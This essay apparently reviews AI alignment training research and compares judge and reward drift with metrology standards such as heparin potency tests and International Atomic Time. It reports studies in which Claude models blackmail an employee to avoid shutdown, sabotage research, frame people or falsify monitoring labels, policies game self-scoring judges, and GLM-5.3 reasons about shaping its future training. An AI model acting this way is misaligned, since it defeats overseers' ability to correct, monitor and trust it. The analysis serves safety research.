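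The heparin contamination is much closer to a policy exploiting its reward than anything in the kilogram's history is, because someone altered the product in a way that still satisfied the test. Even if every laboratory had calibrated perfectly against the same standard, the contaminated heparin would still have passed.

An outside definition would not necessarily have helped. The review *Heparins* proposes replacing the stored standard with a unit based on how much heparin speeds up the inactivation of thrombin, a clotting protein, in a purified solution. That would end the drift from replacing vials. It would also exclude the contaminant, but because of the reaction chosen, not because the unit has an outside definition. A clotting test already gives its result in seconds, which are extremely well defined. For goals such as helpfulness, too, the missing constant is only part of the difficulty,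 because a constant fixes the size of a unit and people still have to decide what to measure.

A defender of epistemic iteration can reply that standards also have to work in use. Investigators discovered the heparin problem through harm to patients rather than disagreement between laboratories. But that kind of correction works only if the harm becomes visible soon enough to trace, and bad strategic advice from a language model might take years to do obvious damage.

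USP responded with tests of heparin's chemical structure, electric charge, molecular size and effects on two clotting proteins. The two effects must also be nearly equal in strength, with a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. A counterfeiter now has to imitate several properties of heparin at once. Szajek and colleagues report that the 2008 spike in adverse events disappeared after the new tests came into use.

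## Written principles and self-written rubrics as the reference

No answer key exists for whether a model should have refused a request, or for how it should tell a user that a business plan is bad. To train such behavior without having people rate every answer, developers usually write down what they want and have a model apply the text. The text stays the same during training, but the standard can still drift because the text affects training only through the model that interprets it, and that model may change.

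### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a model to decline harmful requests without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers instead wrote a "constitution", a list of short principles in plain English, and used it as follows:

1. A model that people have trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply.
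2. Software shows the model a randomly chosen principle and asks it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. This happens several times.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a separate model picks the one that better fits a principle.
5. The researchers fit a reward model to those picks and run reinforcement learning against it.

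Training still used a lot of human data. The reward model learned from about 135,000 comparisons that people had labelled for helpfulness, along with about 183,000 that a model had labelled for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, the example critiques and roughly 42,000 of the harmful requests. The model in step 1 had also learned from human preferences.

The models still drifted when the researchers trained them for too long. Some became overly harsh with users or added the same stock reassurance to most of their answers. The principles and the model that supplied the labels had not changed, so the policy was exploiting a fixed standard.

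### The interpreter problem

If the interpreter also learns, as in the self-rewarding loop, the standard can move in another way. The argument has four premises:

1. The text is fixed.
2. Training uses verdicts, and the text gives a verdict only when a model applies it to an answer.
3. The verdict depends on the model's parameters as well as on the words.
4. Training changes those parameters.

It follows that the verdicts can change while the words stay the same. If J_φ(c, q, a) is the score that a model with parameters φ gives to answer a to question q under text c, the drift after t updates is

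J_φt(c, q, a) − J_φ0(c, q, a).

The difference can be nonzero even though the same c appears in both terms. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* became more lenient in this way while its scoring instruction stayed the same.

A written set of principles is fixed only until somebody revises it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* quotes Anthropic as saying that its constitution for Claude "is likely to change in important ways in the future", and notes that OpenAI writes its equivalent for models zero to three months ahead. Such revisions do little harm to a standard, because developers make them on purpose and can date each version.

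Developers can also make the fourth premise false by freezing the interpreter, as Bai and colleagues did. But the freeze lasts only one generation if developers use each new model to write or grade the training data for the next.

The argument shows only that the applied standard *can* move. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a move. In a fictional test, Claude has the goal of serving American interests and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model reasons that it could not serve those interests after a shutdown, so it should use the affair as leverage. After further training, a model in the same test takes its goal to mean serving American interests "through legitimate means" and accepts the shutdown.

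In this case, training improved how the model interpreted its goal. The two transcripts were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but the same mechanism could just as easily make the interpretation worse.

A model can also understand the purpose of a standard but get its content wrong. OpenAI describes tests where the right behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly work out that such a test is about alignment, but conclude that it will be rewarded for always following instructions.

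### What a written reason adds

The best reply to the interpreter problem is that a written rule with reasons leaves less room for misreading than a score does. Many different rules could produce the same score. Stating the rule excludes most of them, and explaining the reason for it excludes more.

Read literally, the rule "Never advise users to stop taking a prescribed medicine" forbids telling a user whose throat began to swell after the first tablet not to take another. If the text adds that the rule exists because stopping suddenly can endanger patients, a competent reader can see that it was not meant for this case. People can also compare a verdict with the text and point to the misreading, which they cannot do if they have only a numerical score.

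Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional dilemma, in which it could achieve its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time on average. They then fine-tuned the model on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Harmful action taken |
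|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The model behaved well in every example in the second row, yet learned little from them. In the third row's examples, it behaved similarly well but also discussed its values and explained its choice. The researchers produced these examples by adding an instruction while the model wrote, then deleting it before training. In the most effective version, they instructed the model to oppose deception, be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. The instruction also changed which values the examples expressed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

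The result in the last row is more impressive because the examples differ so much from the test. In these examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a first answer, then received the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions after training was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

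A model that behaved badly in 22 per cent of tests could apply the text well enough to produce training data that nearly eliminated the problem. Scientists similarly used imperfect thermometers to correct the temperature scale. However, rewriting also gave the model a second attempt, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of that attempt from the effect of seeing the text.

In the same research, Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected examples using the reward model from Claude's ordinary training than when they used a language model to check whether the behaviour was acceptable. They think the reward model's scores were a poor measure of good behaviour in these situations.

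Reasons also have a drawback, because a capable model can use them to argue for a conclusion it was already inclined to reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Comparing a judge's written reasons with the text also helps only if those reasons produced the verdict. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

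### How far the lesson carries

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues taught a model the constitution before training it to chat. They used documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, all written by language models. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution also behaved better in the blackmail test, which suggests that they had not just memorised the words.

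But models that learned the text did not necessarily adopt it. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks about a question than when asked what "you" think about it. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model.

To test whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning, the researchers trained four versions of a smaller Claude model. The three that had already learned the constitution kept their advantage throughout. This was a fairly easy test of drift because the models were rewarded for avoiding harm, which is also a goal of the constitution.

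A harder test would use rewards that conflict with the constitution, such as rewards for passing a software test by any means. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat under such rewards, and they write that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a related project in which AI agents devised the alignment training. It said it had not tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

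The evidence on new situations is mixed. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate of harmful actions on that test but did not improve results on broader audits. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too, despite having seen much less text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

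Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This broad judgement is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which come from experiments on older models. Some training on principles can generalise well even if much alignment training does not. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. The falsified labels matter most here, because a model that falsifies labels cannot serve as a judge, however good its written instructions are.

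The interpreter argument may be too simple in treating the model as something that training only acts on. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models. This happened in ordinary behavioural tests that did not mention training.

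In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve those goals by behaving well during training. Højmark and Newman suspect that this reasoning grew out of thinking about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. A judge that reasoned this way might choose verdicts for their effect on its successors, although the examples concern a model's own behaviour rather than its grading.

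### Rubrics that change with the policy

A constitution is too general to settle whether an answer about tax or poetry deserves a 6 or an 8. Many developers therefore use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a single question, and have a model write them. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to write better rubrics. The method changes the rubrics but keeps the model that interprets them frozen.

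One model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and the rubrics. A much smaller frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric. Training alternates between two phases of 50 updates each. In one, the model learns to write answers that score well. In the other, it learns to write rubrics that help the judge tell a preferred answer a⁺ from a worse one a⁻. The reward for a rubric r is

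R = 0.7 [J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)] + 0.3 F,

where J is the judge's score and F is 1 if the rubric has a format that the judge can use and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the preferred answer 0.8 and the other 0.3, the rubric earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. With the scores reversed it earns −0.05.

With no person judging which answer is better, the main method is to prefer the model's current answer to one from 20 to 100 updates earlier, on the assumption that the model has improved since then.

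That assumption carries a lot of weight. Suppose that a criterion is either met or not, and the judge scores accordingly. Its average margin is then

(share of new answers that meet it) − (share of old answers that meet it).

A criterion therefore earns reward for describing whatever has become more common, whether good or bad. Suppose the share of correct answers has risen from 60 to 65 per cent and the share with a table from 30 to 50 per cent. A rubric that rewards tables then earns a margin of 0.20, while one that rewards correctness earns at most 0.05. In the next phase, the policy earns reward for including tables, so they become even more common.

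Li and colleagues also describe two other sources of pairs. In one, the model guesses what question an existing answer was responding to, then answers the guessed question. This produces a worse answer that may be off the point, and it doesn't depend on the policy improving. In the other, the model writes the preferred answer with the rubric in view. This is circular, because if the rubric includes a criterion for tables, the model will tend to write answers with tables, and those answers will then score higher. The paper describes the default method as a mix of all three sources, but in its comparison of designs, the best result is attributed to pairs of old and new answers alone.

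Li and colleagues compared policies trained with different rewards on twelve tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills. They also measured how often each reward picked the best answer in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the labelled answer set that Zhou and colleagues used. The same small judge applied all the rubrics in this table. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores.

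| Reward | RewardBench 2 | All twelve tests | Two programming tests | Other ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3% | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% | 57.1% | 60.2% |

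EvoLM has the best average, but its whole advantage over using the untrained model's rubrics comes from programming. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, it scored 42.2 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent with the untrained model's rubrics. This is disappointing because rubrics are meant for tasks that have no answer key.

The Skywork model was by far the most accurate on stored answers but produced the worst policy. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation of a fixed standard, and argue that rubrics avoid the problem by changing with the policy. Their figures only weakly support this. Rubrics from untrained models did not change with the policy either, yet they did much better than Skywork. Freezing the trained rubric writer lowered the score by only 1 point, which is less than the difference between some EvoLM settings.

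The policy's scores also depended surprisingly little on the quality of the reward. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters was 22.1 per cent accurate on RewardBench 2, about what guessing would give, but the policy trained with it still averaged 67.9. Qwen models have improved under random rewards before, so these tests may partly measure abilities that almost any training would bring out.

A better check on the rubrics is to compare them with criteria written by experts. On health questions, EvoLM's rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the experts' criteria 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4.1's rubrics. On research questions, the figures were 59.3 and 51.0 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the training helped, but EvoLM's rubrics still ranked about two in five pairs differently from the experts' criteria.

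The rubrics became more specific during training. The share of criteria that consisted of only a label fell from 21.9 to 0.3 per cent, and the share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80 per cent of its weight on whether the answer gave an area of 144. The model had solved the problem and used its own answer as the grading standard, much like the judge that Chenyu Zhou made commit to an answer before grading.

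That explains how a weak judge can grade mathematics, but it brings the same weakness when the model's own solution is wrong.

Li and colleagues also trained the rubric writer with five small judges, to try to make its rubrics work with judges it had not seen. Rewarding agreement among the five had mixed results. With OLMo-3-7B as the new judge, accuracy on another set of labelled answers rose from 40.2 to 46.2 per cent under one version of the reward but fell to 31.1 per cent under another.

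### Removing the fixed examples

EvoLM checks rubrics against pairs from the policy. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets both the standard and the system it grades change, but ties the standard to a few fixed examples. The system is an AI agent that writes and revises its own skills. The standard is a metric that combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw in the agent's output.

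An evolutionary search keeps, changes or discards detectors based on how well the metric agrees with ten fixed reference items and how much the detectors agree with one another on unlabelled outputs. The researchers then audit the metric against other fixed items that the search never uses.

The tests covered programming, database queries and report writing. Agents trained with the evolved metric improved 88 to 110 per cent as much as the same agents trained with true answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. Removing the safeguards based on fixed items made the metric collapse into a detector with no real content, but removing the rules for retiring and replacing detectors did not.

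When agreement is the only standard left, detectors can collapse into never finding a flaw, because they then agree with each other perfectly. Similarly, a model that answers 0 to every question gets full marks from a majority vote. Even one fixed item with a known flaw is enough to show that the detectors miss flaws.

Ten items are much less useful for showing that a metric is accurate. A detector that misjudges 20 per cent of outputs still has an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten right. A search that tries a hundred such detectors will find about eleven that pass by luck, which is why the separate audit matters.

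The fixed items did not prevent every failure: in report writing, the agent evolved skills that exploited the rubric. An independent judge caught this, and the researchers repaired the metric by adding one detector. A task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77 per cent of the pairs where it had a preference. Because the detectors are separate and readable, the researchers could fix the metric without retraining a judge. They still needed a judge outside the loop to find the fault, and a policy can become convincing to outside judges too, as the Qwen policy did in Zhou's audit.

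## Atomic time: many clocks corrected by a few

A few fixed items kept the evolving metric in *Who Grades the Grader?* from becoming empty. International timekeepers have used a similar arrangement since 1977. They average hundreds of ordinary atomic clocks to get a steady time scale, then correct its rate with far fewer, more accurate instruments.

The second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwave radiation that makes a caesium-133 atom switch between two energy states. Timekeepers often express a clock's rate error as parts in 10¹⁵. A clock with an error of one part in 10¹⁵ gains or loses about 32 nanoseconds a year.

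### The free-running scale

Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Optical Clocks Achieves First-Ever Steering of International Atomic Time* (2026) puts the number of clocks in the average at more than 400. They belong to 94 laboratories in 71 countries, according to the minutes in BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting*, though not every laboratory sends data every month. BIPM (2020) describes how its staff turn the readings into a single scale:

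1. Every five days, each laboratory records how far its clocks differ from its own local time. Satellite signals link the laboratories' local times to one another.
2. Software predicts how each clock should have run over the month, based on its past behaviour.
3. The software combines the clocks into a weighted average, the *free atomic scale*, or EAL from its French name.
4. BIPM compares EAL's rate with the few instruments that reproduce the defined second accurately.
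5. If necessary, BIPM changes the small rate correction that it adds to EAL. The result is International Atomic Time (TAI).

In step 3, BIPM tries to make EAL stable, meaning that its rate stays the same. It makes "no attempt" to match the defined second and leaves accuracy to the last two steps. Arias reported in *Improvements in International Timekeeping* (2005) that commercial caesium clocks were accurate only to 5,000 parts in 10¹⁵, but that their rates fluctuated by only about 10 parts in 10¹⁵ over five days. An average of hundreds of clocks is even steadier. In its report for 2011 to 2015, BIPM estimated that EAL fluctuated by about 0.3 parts in 10¹⁵ over a month.

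As with the kilogram's working standards, comparing N clocks gives only N − 1 independent differences. Panfilo and Arias, in *Studies and possible improvements on EAL algorithm*, show that the predictions in step 2 supply the missing equation:

Σ w_i x_i = Σ w_i p_i.

Here x_i is the difference between EAL and clock i, p_i is the predicted value of that difference, and w_i is the clock's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The equation sets the scale so that the weighted average of the clocks' departures from their predictions is zero. If every clock speeds up in a way the predictions don't include, EAL speeds up with them, and the change can't be detected by comparing the clocks.

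Since January 2014, BIPM has given the most weight to clocks with predictable rates. Before that, it favoured clocks with constant rates, which put hydrogen masers at a disadvantage. Masers are very steady clocks, but their rates change by a similar amount each month. BIPM also caps the weight of each clock so that a few excellent ones do not dominate.

Capping each clock's weight does not protect the average from a fault that many clocks share. Lick Observatory's *Early atomic time scales* describes how the US Naval Observatory gained most of the statistical weight in the 1970s by buying more caesium clocks than any other laboratory. The Naval Observatory kept them in a laboratory without air conditioning, where seasonal changes in humidity altered the clocks' rates, and the same seasonal variation appeared in international time.

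The average also ran fast throughout the 1970s. Lick Observatory attributes this to the averaging method, which was designed for stability. On 1 January 1977 the International Time Bureau, which ran the scale before BIPM, lowered TAI's rate by one part in a trillion (1,000 parts in 10¹⁵), or 32 microseconds a year. The bureau kept the uncorrected scale under the name EAL, and timekeepers have maintained the two separately since.

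### The few accurate instruments

A *primary frequency standard* is a caesium instrument whose operators have worked out how much each known effect shifts its rate. Most are now fountains, in which lasers cool a cloud of caesium atoms and toss it upwards through a microwave field. In November 2020, the known effects shifted the Swiss fountain's rate by a total of 68.7 parts in 10¹⁵. Gravity contributed 59.7, a magnetic effect 24.0 and heat radiation −16.7. After the operators subtracted the total, the remaining uncertainty was 1.4, about a fiftieth of the total shift.

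BIPM's *Mean fractional deviation of the TAI scale interval from that of TT* lists 13 primary standards for 2018 to 2020, and seven secondary standards that use other atoms or transitions. Many run only part of the time. Italy's fountain, for example, operated for 165 days in 2020, and the ordinary clocks maintained the scale between its measurements.

Laboratories can examine each instrument closely because there are so few. When Britain's fountain began to give inconsistent results, its operators rewired its electrical grounding and removed stray magnetisation. They then ran it for about a year to regain confidence, and at first used its data only internally.

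Primary standards can share errors too. Petit explains in *Atomic Timescales and Pulsars* that heat radiation shifts the frequency of every caesium standard at room temperature by about 20 parts in 10¹⁵. In 1996 the international committee for time required all laboratories to correct for this, and BIPM changed TAI's rate by that amount over two years.

The Italian fountain now provides a partial check on that correction. It runs at about −185 °C, where heat radiation shifts its rate by only 0.15 parts instead of nearly 17. In 2020 its results differed from BIPM's combined value by 0.13 parts on average, with an uncertainty of 0.37. If the other laboratories' corrections for heat had been wrong by a tenth, the difference would probably have been much larger.

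Pulsars, collapsed stars that rotate very regularly and send out radio pulses as they turn, offer a check on atomic time that does not depend on caesium. Hobbs and colleagues, whose work Petit reviews, built a time scale from 18 years of observations of 19 pulsars, and it clearly showed the rate change of 1996 to 1998. But astronomers have to estimate each pulsar's rate and its steady slowing from the same observations, so they would mistake a constant rate error or a steady drift in atomic time for a property of the pulsars.

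### A drift that the clocks shared

By 2009, EAL's rate was drifting by about 0.4 parts in 10¹⁵ every month. Panfilo and Arias measured this against TT(BIPM), a scale that BIPM recalculates each year from all the primary standards' data. BIPM does not revise TAI after publishing it, but each version of TT(BIPM) can correct earlier years.

The software had assumed that each clock would keep the previous month's rate, which is a poor assumption for an ageing clock. When Panfilo and Arias left out the hydrogen masers, the drift fell to 0.24 parts a month, so the masers accounted for about 40 per cent of it. Ageing caesium clocks could explain the rest. A sample of 100 caesium clocks had drifted by an average of 0.3 parts a month, and caesium clocks held about 80 per cent of the total weight, so they would contribute about 0.24 parts a month.

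### How hard to correct

A simple model shows what monthly corrections can do about such a drift. Suppose that the scale's rate drifts by d each month, and that BIPM removes a fraction g of the offset it measures. If o_n is the offset in month n, then

o_(n+1) = (1 − g) o_n + d.

This is the earlier formula for repeated correction with k = 1 − g. The offset stops growing when each correction equals the month's drift, so that g o = d, and it settles at

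o = d/g.

With d = 0.5 and g = 0.25, it settles at 2 units, where each month's correction of 0.5 cancels that month's drift.

| Months | Offset without correction | Offset with g = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 1.94 |
| 24 | 12.0 | 2.00 |

A constant offset is therefore no evidence that the drift has stopped. The scale is still drifting as fast as before, and the offset would grow again if the corrections ended.

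A larger g leaves a smaller offset but lets in more of the reference's noise. Suppose that each measurement of the offset has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Every correction then adds an error of size gσ, and later corrections gradually remove it. The variance V of the resulting noise settles where

V = (1 − g)² V + g²σ²,

which gives a standard deviation of

σ √(g/(2 − g)).

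The table uses d = 0.5 and σ = 2. The total error is √(offset² + noise²).

| Fraction removed, g | Settled offset | Noise from the reference | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.46 | 5.02 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.06 |

Removing half the offset works best here. Removing all of it makes the scale as noisy as the reference and wastes the clocks' stability. If the drift were only 0.1 a month, removing a quarter would be the best option in the table, with a total error of 0.86. Reducing the drift at its source therefore both shrinks the offset and allows gentler corrections.

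No choice of g protects against an error that all the references share. If every primary standard is wrong by b, the offset settles at d/g + b, and a small g only delays the effect of b.

A developer who corrected a drifting judge with a small batch of true labels each round would face the same trade-off. But a clock's rate error is a single number, so one correction fixes every interval the clock measures, whereas correcting a judge's average score would not remove a bias towards long answers.

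### BIPM's corrections in practice

Arias explains that BIPM generally corrected the time scale's rate only when the offset exceeded 2.5 times its uncertainty, to avoid correcting for noise. It also tried to keep each correction smaller than the scale's natural fluctuations, much as the kilogram's task group limits changes to the consensus value.

From 1998 to 2004, BIPM made corrections of 1 part in 10¹⁵, each lasting at least two months, but TAI still moved significantly away from the defined second. These corrections could offset at most 0.5 parts in 10¹⁵ of drift a month on average. If the drift was already near the 0.4 parts a month that Panfilo and Arias later measured, the corrections could do very little to reduce an existing error. In July 2004, BIPM switched to corrections of up to 0.7 parts in 10¹⁵, which it could make every month.

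In the last years of the drift, BIPM limited its monthly corrections to 0.5 parts in 10¹⁵. It put the drift at 0.013 parts a day, or about 0.4 a month, so the corrections gained only 0.1 parts a month. TAI's second was 5.9 parts too long in July 2011, and removing that error at this rate would have taken almost five years. In August 2011 BIPM instead changed the clock model so that its predictions allowed for steady ageing in both masers and caesium clocks. BIPM reports that the drift then disappeared completely.

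With the drift gone, corrections of 0.5 parts a month could clear an error of 5.9 in about a year. BIPM made its last correction of that period in October 2012 and needed no more through the end of its report in 2015. The primary standards had shown for years that something was wrong, but monthly corrections to the scale did not remove the cause, and the lasting fix came from finding out why the clocks drifted.

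TAI still wanders, and between 2018 and 2020 its monthly offset ranged from +0.66 to −0.67 parts in 10¹⁵, with uncertainties of 0.11 to 0.23. In 23 of the 36 months the offset was more than 2.5 times its uncertainty, so most of this movement was real. BIPM's figures do not show the cause. The largest offset amounts to only about 21 nanoseconds a year, and measuring it requires the accurate standards.

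BIPM has also smoothed the corrections to its weekly preview of civil time, which it publishes for laboratories that can't wait for the monthly results. BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* (2025) reports that BIPM used to correct the preview with abrupt jumps in time. Since June 2025, it has adjusted the preview's rate gradually instead, and the preview has stayed within 1 nanosecond of the final scale.

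### Optical clocks

The newest references are optical clocks, which use light instead of microwaves. The light in a strontium clock oscillates about 47,000 times faster than caesium's radiation, so it divides time much more finely. According to Dimarcq and Tavella's *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the SI second*, the best caesium fountains are accurate to about 1 part in 10¹⁶, and optical clocks are 100 times more accurate.

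Optical clocks in Japan were calibrating TAI by 2020, and clocks in the United States, Britain and France have also done so. China's first contribution came from the strontium clock NTSC-Sr2, which BIPM used to calibrate TAI for January 2026. Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* reports that a strontium clock in Paris completed a year-long series of calibrations in April 2026.

So far, International Atomic Time (TAI) has gained much less accuracy than the clocks would allow. NTSC-Sr2 has an uncertainty below 0.002 parts in 10¹⁵, but the Paris calibrations had a total uncertainty of about 0.2 parts in 10¹⁵. Comparing a clock with TAI usually requires a satellite link, which adds uncertainty. In a 2020 calibration by the Japanese strontium clock NICT-Sr1, the clock contributed 0.07 parts in 10¹⁵ and the link contributed 0.28.

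Optical clocks can also be wrong for mundane reasons. In a calibration report for June 2026, NICT, the Japanese institute that runs the clock NICT-Sr1, describes a voltage difference of about 3 millivolts that it considers a source of bias in the clock's laser. Staff noticed the problem when they connected two parts of the apparatus differently and the measured rate of a hydrogen maser changed. As in Regnault's thermometer tests, they found it without a better instrument, by changing something that should not have affected the result.

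Strontium clocks face another limit because caesium still defines the second. Laboratories have to know strontium's frequency in terms of caesium's before they can use a strontium clock to calibrate TAI. In 2020 the recommended value for that frequency had an uncertainty several times larger than NICT-Sr1's own. Better strontium clocks alone cannot reduce that uncertainty, because part of it comes from the caesium standards.

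Metrologists therefore plan to redefine the second using optical clocks, and BIPM's minutes from March 2026 give 2030 as the target for a decision. Optical clocks do not yet contribute to TAI regularly enough to meet one of the conditions for the change. The committee for time also has to choose between a definition based on a single kind of atom and one that combines several.

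## Training with a small share of outside truth

The BIPM corrects the average of hundreds of ordinary clocks with a few accurate instruments. Developers can similarly let some ground truth affect the training of a model that scores its own answers, instead of using that truth only for an audit, as Chenyu Zhou did. Researchers have tried giving the judge some of the correct answers, training it on tasks that software can check, adjusting its scores once using labelled examples, and waiting for events to show which answers were right. These experiments used anywhere from about one known answer per update to an outcome for every training question.

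### Known answers for one question in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K arithmetic problems without an answer key. Each update goes as follows:

1. The policy writes six solutions to each question.
2. Software shows each solution to the current model, which is also the judge, and asks whether the answer is correct.
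3. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes".
4. Software subtracts the average reward for that question and makes the better-scoring solutions more probable.

Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent in a short run, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. Rentschler and Roberts then continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. They give the length of this longer run only relative to the point of levelling off, not as a number of updates.

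One problem is to find how much more Danny must spend to reach an $18 minimum for free delivery after ordering $15 of food. The collapsed policy gave the answer as 12 before doing any work, misstated the cost of the order as $18, then calculated 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Other solutions repeated the final answer many times or called it "the only logical conclusion". Averaging the live judge's reward with the rewards of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

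The remedy was to include the correct answers to some of the questions in the judge's instructions, without ever showing them to the policy. With known answers for 10 per cent of the questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run, and with 1 per cent it declined only slightly. Each update used 96 questions, so 1 per cent is about one known answer per update. If the questions with known answers were chosen at random, about 38 per cent of updates (0.99⁹⁶) had none. GSM8K has about 7,500 training questions, so 1 per cent would be about 75 answers in total.

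### Why so little can be enough

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The shape of the reward offers a more specific explanation. Suppose the policy can either solve a question honestly or use a trick that makes a wrong answer convincing. Where the judge has no known answer, the trick raises the reward by g. Where the judge has one, the trick lowers the reward by c. If a share p of the questions have known answers and the policy can't tell which, the trick loses on average when p c > (1 − p) g, or

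p > g/(g + c).

If the judge's probability of "Yes" is 0.95 for an honest correct answer and 0.99 for the trick, the trick gains only ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. If a known answer exposes the trick and the probability falls to 0.0001, the loss is about 9.2, because the logarithm falls steeply near zero. Known answers for less than half a per cent of the questions would then be enough to make the trick score lower on average than an honest answer. The table repeats the calculation for less capable judges and for a reward that uses the probability instead of its logarithm.

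| Judge's probability for an honest correct answer | Share needed, logarithm as reward | Share needed, probability as reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.3% | 16.0% |
| 0.50 | 6.9% | 32.9% |

The required share therefore depends on how well the judge recognises honest work, and Qwen is good at school arithmetic. It also depends on how the update scales rewards. Rentschler and Roberts left out the usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With that division, a gain of 0.04 counts as much as a loss of 9.2. In the simplest case, where the trick is the only difference between solutions, the required share would rise to 50 per cent. Real solutions differ in other ways too, which would weaken the effect, but 1 per cent might still be much too low for a standard training recipe.

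The self-scored part of a reward can still do harm when every training question has a label. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions. One run rewarded only exact matches with the true answer. The other added a self-scored reward for sticking to the supplied passage. The added reward raised the score on a separate test of faithfulness to a passage from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent. But it lowered average accuracy on the original kinds of question from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent. On DROP, a set that often requires counting or arithmetic, it lowered accuracy from 50.7 to 24.2 per cent, which was below the untrained model's 33.3.

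### Training the judge on tasks that software can check

A developer can also use ground truth to improve the judge, in the hope that it will then judge better where there is none. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *SPELL* for questions about long documents, which people find hard to grade. They cite human accuracy of 25.1 per cent on very long multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing.

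In SPELL, one model takes three roles. As questioner, it writes a question and a reference answer from some of the documents. As responder, it answers the question eight times, given all the documents. As verifier, it compares each response with the reference answer eight times and takes a majority vote. A response earns a reward if the majority accepts it or if it contains the reference answer word for word.

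The verifier learns to agree with the majority of its own judgments, which could reinforce its errors. To prevent this, SPELL trains the verifier only on cases where the majority also agrees with the word-for-word check. The table gives average scores on six tests for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 |
| Full method | 47.2 |
| Verifier never updated | 46.8 |
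| Verifier updated without the word-for-word filter | 45.7 |
| Word-for-word check only, no verifier | 44.0 |

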